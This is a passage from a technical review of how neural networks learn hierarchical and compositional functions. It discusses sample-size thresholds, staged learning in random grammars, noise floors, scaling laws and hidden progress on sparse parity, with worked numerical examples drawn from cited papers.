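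Daniely trained a residual network one layer at a time. Each layer in such a network adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Once the network predicts the simplest labels, the next ones become easy functions of its output. Learning them requires output values close to the true labels, not just correct signs, so the proof uses extra layers at each level, each of which shrinks the remaining loss. For a fixed polynomial degree, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and labels and with the size of the polynomials' coefficients.

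This result allows much deeper computations than the random hierarchy model, in which the number of levels is the logarithm of the input length. With s = 2, an input of a million symbols has only about 20 levels. The number of levels in Daniely's hierarchies can grow polynomially with the input size. These hierarchies can also include a cryptographic function as one of the labels, although learning such a function from its final output alone is probably intractable.

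Supplying labels for the hidden symbols reduces the number of examples needed. If each example in the small grammar also listed its six hidden symbols, a learner would only have to see every rule. On average, about 300 random examples would show all 64 top-level pairs, compared with the predicted 4,096 examples needed when only the class label is visible.

Daniely acknowledges that a training example in practice usually has only one of its labels, but argues, without measuring it, that the internet as a whole provides labels at many levels of complexity. If the argument is right, language models should learn some skills from less data than the theory predicts for training on final labels alone. For instance, worked sums in the training text would show a model the carrying step that a list of totals leaves out.

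### Predicting the next symbol instead of the class

Predicting the next symbol, as language models do, changes the learning curve. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) used the same kind of grammar but trained networks to predict the last symbol of each string from the others. The example with m = v = 8 does not work for this task, because all strings are equally likely, so the first seven symbols carry no information about the eighth. Cagnetta and Wyart instead used 32 symbols with eight rules each, again with s = 2 and L = 3, so only a quarter of all pairs are legal.

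A class label is equally far from every pair at the bottom of the tree, but the last symbol has close and distant relatives. Its neighbour has the same parent, the two symbols before that have the same grandparent, and the first four are related to it only through the root. With each level, the correlation with the last symbol falls by a factor of m, so detecting it takes m² times as many examples. Cagnetta and Wyart derive the thresholds

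P_ℓ = v·m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1)),

where ℓ is the number of levels up to the common ancestor. Their formulas give the following values for this grammar.

| Context the network can use | Examples needed | Average number of candidates for the last symbol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32 |
| The neighbouring symbol | About 340 | 8.7 |
| The previous three symbols | About 22,000 | 3.1 |
| All seven symbols | About 1.4 million | 1.7 |

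The first improvement needs only a table of legal pairs, without an intermediate representation. For the other improvements, the network can merge synonyms based on their correlation with the last symbol, just as it does using their correlation with class labels. It then has to track a few hidden symbols instead of every possible context.

Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on data sets of different sizes. The test loss fell in steps near the predicted thresholds. When they limited the context to one or three symbols, the loss stopped falling after the first or second step, which confirms that each later step comes from using more context. In convolutional networks trained on a four-level grammar, the hidden layers also began to ignore differences between synonyms near the predicted thresholds. They describe the match with the transformers'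 loss curves as qualitative, and they have not proved that gradient descent must learn the grammar level by level.

The number of examples needed to reach the later steps depends on the architecture. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, found that loss fell faster for convolutional networks than for transformers. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so a rule learned near the end of the string applies everywhere, and the network can detect correlations with hidden symbols directly. In the grammar with 32 symbols, this would lower the last threshold from 1.4 million examples to about 175,000. Networks with the same local connections but separate weights at each position matched the convolutional networks for the first two steps and then fell behind, which suggests that weight sharing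 is the cause.

The training objective has an even larger effect. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026), the network predicts its own hidden representation of another part of the input. Once it has found the symbols at one level, it predicts those instead of the visible ones, so the next level is no harder to learn than the last. It needs about v·m³ examples at any depth, up to logarithmic factors, compared with v·m^(L+1) for predicting visible symbols. With v = 32 and m = 8, going from three levels to six raises the number of examples needed from about 130,000 to 67 million when predicting visible symbols, but the number stays near 16,000 when predicting hidden representations. Korchinski and colleagues proved this for a clustering algorithm, under assumptions about the grammar, and measured nearly the same growth with m in a neural network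 trained end to end. A series of widely spaced steps therefore results from the objective as well as the grammar.

The grammar is also unusually regular. Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the sharp steps in its correlations to the fixed tree, the equal probabilities of the rules and the absence of ambiguity. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) relaxes two of these assumptions by letting each symbol expand into either two or three others, which also makes some strings ambiguous. With three levels, this allows 1,872 tree shapes and strings of 8 to 27 symbols. Transformers still learned in clear stages, and probes of their hidden layers linked each stage to a particular level of hidden symbols. However, Parley measured the loss only on strings in which every symbol expands into three others, the hardest shape to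 learn, and an average over all shapes could look smoother. Parley also doesn't derive how many examples each stage needs.

Cagnetta and Wyart also tested part of their theory on real text, using character-level data from Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles. In the Shakespeare text, the correlation between characters falls gradually with distance, and they estimate that doubling the usable context takes about seven times as much data. Networks with a short context stopped improving at roughly the predicted training set sizes. With a long context, the loss followed a smooth power law instead of falling in steps. These results support the link between the amount of data and the usable context, but the experiments didn't test whether the networks had merged synonyms or recovered a hidden grammar.

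## Theory: when stages produce one jump, several steps or no learning

For both polynomial targets and random grammars, a learner can find a feature once the feature's signal in the labels exceeds the noise of a finite sample. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* extends this comparison to any layer of a network. Whether a learning curve shows one jump, several steps or no improvement depends on how much data each stage needs and whether the early stages leave any signal.

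### The noise floor

Neural Low-Degree Filtering, the method in that paper, builds a network one layer at a time. A candidate feature φ is a weighted sum of the current layer's outputs, with weights whose squares add to 1. Its score is the average of yφ² over the training examples, where y is the label. The method keeps the candidates with the largest scores, positive or negative, along with the one that correlates best with the label directly. It passes them through random nonlinear functions to form the next layer and repeats the search there.

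With unlimited data, the best candidate would have a true score, ρ. In a finite sample, every score also contains a random error, and a search over very many candidates can turn up one that scores well by chance. The largest such error is the noise floor. The paper's theorem puts it at no more than about r√(D/n), where n is the number of examples, r is the largest variance of any remaining candidate, and D is the effective dimension. A feature therefore becomes learnable at about

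n = r²D/ρ².

The effective dimension D counts the directions in which the layer's outputs vary, giving less weight to those with little variance. A direction with variance λ counts as λ/(λ + r). Suppose r is 1 and a layer has 100 directions with variance 1 and 10,000 with variance 0.01. Each high-variance direction counts as a half and each low-variance one as about a hundredth, so D is about 149 instead of 10,100. A feature with a score of 0.1 then needs about 15,000 examples, and one with a score of 0.05 needs about 60,000.

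For the Gaussian polynomial targets, all directions of degree k have the same variance, so D is about d^k and the formula gives the familiar threshold of d^(k+ε).

The theorem puts an upper limit on the noise, so it shows how much data is enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors, but not that a learner with less data must fail. It also applies to the filtering method itself. Gradient descent approximates the same calculation early in layer-wise training, provided that the weights start very small and those of later layers are much smaller still. The paper offers the wider connection to deep networks as a hypothesis.

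### How a feature emerges from the noise

The largest scores are eigenvalues of a label-weighted matrix like the one Tabanelli and colleagues use. If the labels had nothing to do with the inputs, this matrix would contain only noise, and its eigenvalues would fill a continuous band called the bulk. A real feature contributes an eigenvalue of size ρ. With little data, the bulk is wide enough to cover that eigenvalue. More data narrows the bulk until the eigenvalue lies outside it.

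Random matrix theory has an exact formula for the simplest version of this transition, a single feature in a very large symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise. When the amount of data, n, is below a threshold n*, the leading eigenvector is unrelated to the feature. Above the threshold, the squared overlap between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match, equals 1 − n*/n. Recovery therefore starts at a definite point but is gradual, with the squared overlap reaching 0.5 at twice the threshold and 0.9 at ten times the threshold.

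Predictions improve even more gradually when the label depends on products of features. If the label is the product of two independent features, each recovered with squared overlap q, the learner can explain a fraction q² of the label's variance. This is 3% at 1.2 times the threshold, 25% at twice and 81% at ten times.

Several features can also emerge at different sample sizes. In a simulation with 100 inputs and ten hidden features, Tabanelli and colleagues found ten eigenvalues outside the bulk at a million examples, ten times the predicted scale of 100,000. The second step of their target has random coefficients, so the ten features have unequal eigenvalues. A feature whose eigenvalue is a third as large as another's needs nine times as much data.

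### One jump or several

In staged learning, a later stage can't begin until the earlier ones have succeeded. Each stage therefore becomes learnable at its own threshold or at the highest threshold among the earlier stages, whichever is larger.

The targets of Dandi and colleagues show both outcomes. Learning the d^ε projections takes about d^(1+ε) examples. Once the projections are known, learning h, a polynomial of degree k in them, takes about d^(kε) examples. The table gives two cases for d = 100 and ε = 1/2.

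| Degree k | Projections | h, if the projections are known | Learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | d^1.5 (1,000 examples) | d (100) | One jump, at 1,000 |
| 4 | d^1.5 (1,000) | d² (10,000) | Two jumps, at 1,000 and 10,000 |

With k = 2, a network that has enough data to learn the projections has ten times as much as it needs to learn h, so both stages succeed together. With k = 4, a network with 1,000 examples has learned the projections but can fit only the parts of the target that are of degree three or lower in the projections. It needs 10,000 examples to fit the rest.

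Longer hierarchies follow the same rule. Dandi and colleagues also consider a target that reduces the inputs to d^ε₁ projections, then to d^ε₂ polynomial features, and finally to one number. They argue heuristically that the three stages need about d^(1+ε₁), d^(kε₁+ε₂) and d^(k′ε₂) examples, where k and k′ are the degrees of the two polynomials. If ε₁ = 0.6, ε₂ = 0.3, k = 3 and k′ = 2, the exponents are 1.6, 2.1 and 0.6. The third stage needs fewer examples than the second, so this target has only two jumps, at about 1,600 and 16,000 examples for d = 100. For such deeper targets, Dandi and colleagues prove only that a network can learn the final number if it already has the exact results of the previous stage.

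The number of jumps can therefore differ from the number of stages. The random grammars fit this pattern too. Classification has a single threshold because the bottom level is the hardest to learn, while next-symbol prediction has a series of steps because each further level is harder to learn than the last.

A network can be learning in stages even if an experiment that gives it the intermediate results doesn't move the final jump. For k = 2, supplying the projections would move the only jump from 1,000 examples to 100. For k = 4, the final jump would stay at 10,000, because the final stage was already the bottleneck.

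### Steps without stages

A kernel method can't build one feature on another, yet its error also falls in steps, first at about d² examples, then at about d³, and so on. If the target had no quadratic part, learning the cubic part would still take about d³ examples.

Dandi and colleagues distinguish two causes of a jump. Either the learner reduces its effective number of inputs, as when a network replaces 100 inputs with ten projections, or it becomes able to fit a higher-degree polynomial in the inputs it already has. Only the first involves a new intermediate representation. In their simulations, the kernel's error isn't monotonic in the number of examples. It peaks where that number equals the number of features, which is 5,051 for a quadratic kernel with 100 inputs.

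Features in a single layer can also have separate thresholds without depending on one another. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* considers labels that depend on many directions in the input, where the label's correlation with the ith direction falls as i^(−γ). By the noise-floor formula, the ith direction then has a threshold of about d·i^(2γ) examples. With d = 100 and γ = 1, the first three directions become learnable at about 100, 400 and 900 examples, and each would have the same threshold if the others were absent.

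Similar steps can appear over training time. The same paper describes the training of a two-layer network that starts from small weights as a series of plateaus, in which the network learns directions in order of their correlation with the label. The time spent near each plateau is proportional to log d divided by the correlation, so correlations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 give times in the ratio 1:2:4. Here too, the order reflects signal strength, not whether one feature depends on another.

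### How sharp the thresholds are

The theorems apply in the limit of very large d, and their thresholds are values of the sample exponent, log n/log d. A small increase in this exponent can mean many more examples. An increase of 0.4 multiplies the number of examples by about 6 when d = 100 and by about 40 when d = 10,000.

Conversely, a transition can become vertical on this axis without taking place over a narrower range of data. In the single-feature formula, the overlap depends only on n/n*, so raising it from 0 to 90% always takes a tenfold increase in data. That increase raises the exponent by 0.5 for d = 100, 0.25 for d = 10,000 and 0.17 for d = 1,000,000. In the brute-force search for three relevant inputs, however, the transition does become narrower in proportion to the data as the number of inputs grows.

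Exponents also leave out logarithmic factors. In Dandi and colleagues' theorem, each gradient step on the first layer uses a new batch of examples, and their simulations use 15 log d steps, which is 69 for d = 100. If every step used a new batch of 1,000 examples, the total would be 69,000, or about d^2.4 instead of d^1.5. The difference between these exponents disappears as d grows, but very slowly.

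Dandi and colleagues therefore expect the true projections to make up a constant fraction of the first layer's weights above the threshold in their simulations, which use fairly small d, rather than a clean switch from no recovery to full recovery. They report a crossover near the predicted exponent of 1.5. Their curves show the median of 20 seeds, which can look sharper than the average if runs succeed at slightly different sample sizes, because the median switches when half of the runs have succeeded.

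### When there is no signal to start from

ρ is zero when the label has no simple correlation with the first intermediate results. More data then lowers the noise floor but never reveals the feature.

Theorists measure the problem with the information exponent, which is the lowest degree of any polynomial in the hidden directions that correlates with the label. The filtering method detects correlations of degree 1 and 2, so if the exponent is 3 or more, the label-weighted matrix contains no signal in the hidden directions, even with unlimited data. A higher-order version could average products of three features, but searching the resulting three-way array is generally much harder than finding the eigenvectors of a matrix.

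Dandi and colleagues give the parity target y = sign(h₁h₂h₃) as an example of a compositional function. The label is +1 if an even number of the three hidden features are negative and −1 otherwise. Given only one or two of the features, the label is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so nothing guides a network towards any single feature.

Some targets with a high information exponent are easier to learn than they look. The label z³ − 3z doesn't correlate with z or z², but its square correlates with z², so squaring the labels reveals the direction z. Reusing examples in gradient descent can have a similar effect, and Dandi and colleagues expect that reuse would relax their condition. Reuse doesn't help with the parity target, because its label is always +1 or −1, and any function of such a label is the same label, shifted and rescaled.

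Longer parities show that compositional structure doesn't make a function easy to learn. Suppose 64 inputs, each +1 or −1, are multiplied in pairs, and the results are multiplied in pairs again, for six levels in total. Each step is simple, but the final label is uncorrelated with any product of fewer than 64 inputs. It is also extremely sensitive to noise: if each input has a 5% chance of flipping, the new label agrees with the old one only 50.06% of the time. Ren and colleagues cite Li and Mossel's *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (2025) to support the point that hierarchical functions can be hard even for deep networks when the output doesn't correlate with the lower levels. The random grammars in which pairs of symbols carried no information about the label were a milder case of the same failure.

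### Staircases and leaps

Simpler terms in the target can provide the missing signal. In the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each term adds one variable to those already found. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, measure how well a target does this by its leap. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any term introduces when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase has a leap of 1. Removing its middle term raises the leap to 2, and x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3.

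They conjecture that, when gradient descent uses a new example at each step, the total computing time grows as d² for a leap of 1 or 2, and as d to the power of the leap for larger leaps. Each step takes about d operations, so the number of steps grows as d for a leap of 1 or 2 and as d² for a leap of 3. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, under technical conditions on the training. For d = 100, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the conjecture gives about 10,000 steps to learn x₁x₂x₃, and adding the easy term x₁ to the function reduces this to about 100.

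The leap depends on the largest gap in the hierarchy, just as the last jump in a staged target depends on the stage that takes the most training. For a real skill, simpler component skills help only if the training data rewards each one separately and they are close enough together for each to make the next one accessible.

### When the lower layers need repair

A signal can also be present but misleading. Suppose the intermediate result is s = z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal inputs, and the label is s + 0.3s². A lower layer that can represent any quadratic function, trained alone to predict the label, won't learn s. Up to a constant, the best quadratic fit is z₁z₂ + 0.3(z₁² + z₂²), because the s² term has a quadratic component. This fit shares only 74% of its variance with s.

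Layer-wise training then freezes the mistake, and an upper layer that receives only this feature can't recover s from it. In joint training, the upper layer can begin to account for the s² term. The extra terms in the lower layer then no longer reduce the remaining error, so gradient descent can remove them. *Backward Feature Correction* analyses this mechanism. Ren and colleagues cite it for an example where layer-wise training fails, and note that such errors can grow from layer to layer. They also note that the paper's positive result relies on a highly specialised training algorithm, so it doesn't establish that ordinary joint training always corrects such errors.

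If repair is common, the stages in real networks should overlap. The lower layers would first learn a rough version of their feature, the upper layers would start using it, and the lower layers would then make it more accurate. Measurements of the hidden layers should show the intermediate results still improving after the final skill begins to appear.

### Tests on photographs and with joint training

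*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* tests the noise-floor formula on the task of telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. It applies the filtering method to random subsets of the images and compares each resulting feature with a reference version computed from 60,000 images. The formula predicted a separate threshold for each feature, and the match with the reference, averaged over 100 subsets, rose near those thresholds.

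This is a more demanding test than the random hierarchy model's rough CIFAR-10 estimate, because it calculates thresholds for individual features from measured properties of the data. But those properties include the feature's true score, which has to come from a large sample, so the formula can't yet forecast a feature nobody has seen. CIFAR-10 also contains only 60,000 images, so the subsets overlap with the reference set and the match has to approach 100% as the subsets grow. Most importantly, the features come from the filtering method, not from a network trained by gradient descent.

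A separate experiment compared layer-wise and joint training in a four-layer network on the same task. It measured how closely the eight main directions in each hidden layer lined up with the features that the filtering method had found, averaged over eight random initialisations. With layer-wise training, the alignment rose in a staircase, as each layer improved during its own training period and the finished layers stayed about the same. Joint training produced no such clean transitions between layers over the first 200 steps.

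The staircase is weak evidence for staging because the training schedule updates one layer at a time, which imposes the sequence. The joint training result is more informative, and suggests that layers can develop together, at least early in training on this task. However, both curves track training steps on a fixed data set, so they don't test whether each feature becomes learnable at a different number of examples.

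Joint training also did better than layer-wise training on test error. The filtering method matched or beat gradient descent when there were few examples or few training steps, but joint training overtook the filtering method with less data and in less time than layer-wise training did.

The simulations by Dandi and colleagues are the closest test of sample thresholds under joint training. Their three-layer networks began to improve near d^1.5 examples under both joint and layer-wise training. Unlike the theorem, the simulations used ordinary gradient descent on mini-batches and varied the strength of the regularisation, which penalises large weights, with the size of the training set. In layer-wise training, restarting the later layers from new random weights made no substantial difference, and neither did using the same examples for all layers. The threshold therefore doesn't seem to depend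 on those details of the proof.

This target cannot test whether joint training also produces two separate jumps where the theory predicts them, because its two thresholds coincide. Testing that would require a different target, such as the case with k = 4.

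## Theory: how many separate thresholds add up to a smooth curve

The targets discussed so far have only a few stages, so their learning curves have only a few jumps. A language model learns a huge number of skills. If each skill has its own threshold and the thresholds are spread out in the right way, the jumps can merge into a smooth curve.

### Adding up the drops

Suppose each example tests exactly one skill, and the k-th most common skill appears with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is a positive constant. Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law. Suppose also that a learner fails at a skill until it has seen τ examples of that skill, and then succeeds every time. These assumptions give the remaining loss in four steps.

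1. In D training examples, skill k appears about D·p_k times. Here p_k = k^−(1+a)/ζ, and ζ is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1.
2. The last skill learned, number n, is the one for which D·p_n = τ. This gives n = (D/(ζτ))^(1/(1+a)).
3. The remaining loss is the combined frequency of all skills after n, which is about n^−a/(aζ).
4. Substituting n from step 2 makes the remaining loss proportional to (D/τ)^(−a/(1+a)), a power law.

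For a = 1 and τ = 100, the exponent is −1/2 and the exact sums are as follows.

| Skills learned | Examples needed | Remaining loss, as a share of the initial loss | Size of the latest drop, relative to the loss just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 16,400 | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1.64 million | 0.60% | 1% |

The drops become smaller and closer together. Skill 101 needs only 2% more data than skill 100, so on a plot the staircase soon looks like a smooth curve.

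The same power law would appear if the learner improved gradually at each skill. The error on every skill would then follow the same curve, stretched according to the skill's frequency. The exponent of the total error would stay the same as long as the error on each skill fell faster than the total. A smooth power law is therefore compatible with skills being learned suddenly but isn't evidence for it. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) treats the version with discrete skills as a limiting case of a broader model, which suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel.

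*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exponent doesn't depend on τ either, for a model of this type. If depth reduced the data needed for every skill by a factor of ten, the loss curve would shift left but keep its slope. The slope therefore can't show whether depth reduced the data needed.

### The quantization model and multitask parity

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed this explanation for language models. It calls the skills quanta and assumes that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that their frequencies follow a power law. Its main derivation also assumes that each prediction relies on at most one quantum.

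To show that a network can behave this way, they built a task called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks. The label for each subtask is the parity of three particular task bits, meaning whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The subtask frequencies follow a power law with a = 0.4. Networks with one hidden layer made no progress on each subtask for a while and then learned it quickly. They learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly. Like the target x₁x₂x₃, a parity of three bits has no simpler part to learn first.

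The evidence from real language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues examined the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. The quantization model is consistent with this if most predictions use several quanta, but Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process could be a simpler explanation.

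They also tried to measure the frequencies of the quanta by grouping 10,000 tokens by how similarly training on them would change the smallest model's parameters. The average loss of the Pythia models fell with size as N^(−0.083), so the group sizes should fall with rank as k^(−1.083). The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the prediction, but also with loss falling as N to any power between about −0.04 and −0.44, a range that includes very different loss curves.

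Nam and colleagues made the parity example exactly solvable by giving their simplified model a ready-made function for each skill. The model only has to learn each function's coefficient, which is the product of two parameters. Growth in one parameter speeds up growth in the other, so each skill follows an S-shaped curve over training time. Because the functions never overlap, the skills don't affect one another.

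A real network has to discover the functions, so Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single skill and found that it needed about 800 examples. They then predicted the onsets for five skills with a = 0.6. Dividing 800 by the frequencies gives thresholds of about 1,350 examples for the most common skill and 17,700 for the rarest. The network's onsets were close to the predictions, though somewhat more abrupt. This is a real forecast, but it covers only skills that differ in frequency, not difficulty. The 800 was measured, so the model doesn't explain why a skill needs that many examples.

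### Sudden onsets without depth

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) derives both the sudden onsets and the smooth total from the training of a two-layer network. The target is a sum of many functions, each with its own strength and each depending on a single direction in the input. The functions have an information exponent above 2, so a network that starts from random weights receives very little signal about any direction.

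For the fourth Hermite polynomial, one equation describes a neuron's search for the target direction. Let q be the squared cosine of the angle between the neuron's weights and that direction, so that q is 1 for a perfect match. While q is small, it grows at a rate of 8cq², where c is the strength of that function. With 10,000 inputs, q starts near 0.0001. It is only 0.001 after 90% of the search time and 0.01 after 99%. The neuron then aligns with the direction quickly, and the loss drops.

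Ren, Nichani and colleagues prove that this happens when both layers train together on a new example at each step. They don't assume the skills are independent. Once a neuron has matched a direction, that part of the error disappears, so the other neurons can find the remaining directions. The proof requires very small initial weights and an input dimension much larger than the number of directions.

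If the p-th function has strength p^(−b), with b above 1/2, the network learns it after a time proportional to p^b. The functions not yet learned then contribute a loss proportional to p^(1−2b), so the loss falls with time t as t^(−(2b−1)/b). For b = 0.8, this is t^(−0.75). The loss stops falling when the network runs out of neurons. In a simulation with 1,024 directions, the steps merged into a smooth curve, as predicted.

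So neither the sudden onsets nor the smooth total requires a deep network. The result doesn't show that shallow networks can learn compositional functions efficiently, because this target is itself a two-layer network.

The order in which skills appear is better evidence of staging than their suddenness. If skills are independent and equally hard, a model never has to learn a rarer skill before a more common one. In staged learning it may have to, if the rarer skill is a component of the common one. Michaud and colleagues concede that a network of dependencies might describe language better than their single list.

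### Common and rare rules in one hierarchy

In the random hierarchy model, all rules are equally common, and classification has a single threshold. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, gave the rules at one level unequal frequencies, proportional to k^−(1+a). They assume that a network learns a rule once its effect on the correlations with the label exceeds the sampling noise. For rules at the bottom level, this gives a threshold of

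P_k = v·m^(L−1)/f_k,

where f_k is the probability of a symbol's k-th most common rule, and the number of classes equals the vocabulary size v.

The grammar with eight classes, eight rules per symbol and three levels has a single threshold of 4,096 examples when all rules are equally frequent. With a = 1, the threshold is about 780 examples for each symbol's most common rule and 50,000 for its rarest. The network has to recognise all four pairs of symbols in an input to find the label. The formula therefore predicts that the error, instead of falling all at once, declines gradually from about 82% when the network knows only the most common rules to 55% at 3,100 examples, 25% at 12,500 and zero at 50,000.

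With many more rules, this decline approaches the power law P^(−a/(1+a)), where P is the number of examples. The exponent is the same as for independent skills, but the decline begins only at about v·m^(L−1) examples, which is the threshold for a grammar with one level fewer. The hierarchy determines how many examples the network needs before its error starts to fall, and the rule frequencies determine how fast the error falls afterwards. Convolutional networks trained on two-level grammars followed the predicted curves closely, whether the unequal frequencies were at the bottom or the top level.

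For next-symbol prediction, unequal rule frequencies don't change the overall exponent. Even with equal frequencies, the learning curve has one step for each level of the hierarchy. In the grammar with v = 32 and m = 8, each further level takes about 64 times as much data and reduces the remaining loss by about a factor of four, so the loss falls roughly as P^(−1/3). Rare rules blur each step but don't change the spacing of the steps or the size of the drops. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart confirmed this with transformers on a four-level grammar, for a range of frequency distributions. A smooth curve can therefore come from a long series of stages as well as from many unrelated skills.

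### Thresholds in real text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) applies to ordinary text the idea that each context length has its own threshold. The calculation uses two properties of the text. The correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β), and the uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its limit as n^(−γ).

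With P training tokens, sampling noise is about 1/√P, so correlations at distance n become detectable at about P = n^(2β). A network trained on P tokens can therefore use a context of about P^(1/(2β)) tokens, and its remaining loss should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by language models) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
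| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

For TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much data and removes about 20% of the remaining loss. The loss curves of transformers trained on both texts matched the predicted exponents. The curves for different context lengths also nearly coincided after rescaling by the predicted thresholds, which tests the theory more specifically than the slope alone.

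The prediction depends partly on trained networks. Counting long contexts directly would take far too much text, so Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. The experiments cover usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens.

The formula also assumes that networks quickly learn to use a context once its correlations are detectable. Measurements for contexts of up to 12 tokens support this for transformers. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. They base this on artificial grammars, not on tests with these texts. If they are right, depth could matter for the slope here. But the thresholds concern the length of the context, and the test doesn't show that the networks build one intermediate representation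 on another.

Power laws can also arise without any of this structure. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes. The next node depends only on the current one, and the frequencies contain no power law. The loss still fell as a power law, with an average exponent of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for parameters. A smooth power law in a language model's loss therefore doesn't establish that its skills have power-law frequencies.

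### From data to model size and compute

Applying data thresholds to models of different sizes requires another assumption, such as that a model has room for only a limited number of skills. Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, which makes the number of skills proportional to model size, N, and the remaining loss proportional to N^(−a). Zou and colleagues assume a more general power of N. Nam and colleagues build the limit into their model by giving it only the N most common functions.

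Nam and colleagues then derive the best use of compute, which they define as parameters times training steps. Learning skill N takes a number of steps proportional to N^(1+a), so the compute needed grows as N^(2+a). The same skill therefore appears at a different point on a plot against training steps than on a plot against compute.

| Resource | Amount needed for skill k | Increase from skill 10 to skill 100, for a = 1 |
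|---|---|---|
| Parameters | k | 10 times |
| Training examples or steps | k^(1+a) | 100 times |
| Compute, used optimally | k^(2+a) | 1,000 times |

Two papers derive the capacity limit from the training problem. Ren, Nichani and colleagues prove that a two-layer network learns about as many directions as it has neurons, up to logarithmic factors. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, study a mixture of linear regression tasks that share one hidden layer of width N. They prove that the best network keeps the N features with the largest product of frequency and strength. For example, a feature with strength 1 that occurs in 1% of examples ranks above one with strength 0.015 that occurs in half of them. A small network could learn the lowest-ranked features if trained on them alone, but it drops them when trained on the mixture, even with unlimited data,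 so this threshold in size is separate from any threshold in data.

A second possibility is that developers give larger models more data. Suppose that an example of a skill occurs once in a million tokens and a model needs 1,000 examples to learn the skill. The model then needs a billion tokens, so if every model receives 20 tokens per parameter, the skill first appears at 50 million parameters. The theory doesn't determine the ratio of tokens to parameters, which developers choose. Extra data also can't explain differences among the Pythia models, which all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

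Larger models may also need fewer examples or steps to learn the same skill. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models acquired skills earlier on average, but in the quantization model, greater size adds only capacity. In the theory of Ren, Nichani and colleagues, a wider network is more likely to contain a neuron that starts near a given direction, but at a fixed learning rate this shortens the search by only a logarithmic factor.

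Huang and colleagues propose a stronger effect, based on forgetting. In a narrow network, common tasks keep changing the parameters that a rare task needs. When they withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time, narrow networks learned some of it each time it appeared but forgot it before the next time, while wide networks retained it and improved. They also trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new artificial tasks. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks, and common and rare tasks interfered with each other less in those models. These results support the proposed mechanism in language models, but the proofs cover only the linear regression tasks.

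The separate laws for data and size also don't determine what happens when both are limited, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out for the quantization model. Zou and colleagues assume that the scarcest resource alone determines the loss. Under that assumption, enlarging a model that lacks data or training steps adds no new skills, which conflicts with the earlier onsets in larger Pythia models. A theory that uses a staged data threshold to predict the model size N at which a skill appears would have to derive how the number of examples each stage needs changes with N.

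## Experiments: small networks with a known intermediate step

When researchers design a task, they know which intermediate step a network has to find. They can supply that step to test whether the sudden gain comes earlier, as the staged-learning account predicts. They can also add more steps to test whether the task takes more data or training.

### Progress behind a flat curve

An early example is sparse parity, where the label is the product of k particular inputs, a general form of the target x₁x₂x₃. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on this task, from single neurons to transformers, using new examples at each step. Their main experiments had up to 30 inputs and k up to 4. With almost every architecture, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly.

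The networks did not find the right inputs by random guessing. A random search would sometimes succeed very early, but none of a million training runs did. Training time also depended much more on a network's starting weights than on the examples it received.

Barak and colleagues traced the progress to a small bias in the gradient. No single input correlates with the label, but because a neuron's response is a nonlinear function of all its inputs, the average gradient is slightly larger for the weights on the relevant ones. If four of 51 inputs determine the label, and a single ReLU neuron starts with all its weights equal to 1, their formula gives an average gradient of about 0.0011 for each relevant weight and 0.00007 for each of the others. The sampling error in a batch of 128 examples is about 0.06, much larger than either. Over thousands of batches the errors cancel, and the relevant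 weights grow larger than the others. In the experiments, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually while the loss stayed flat.

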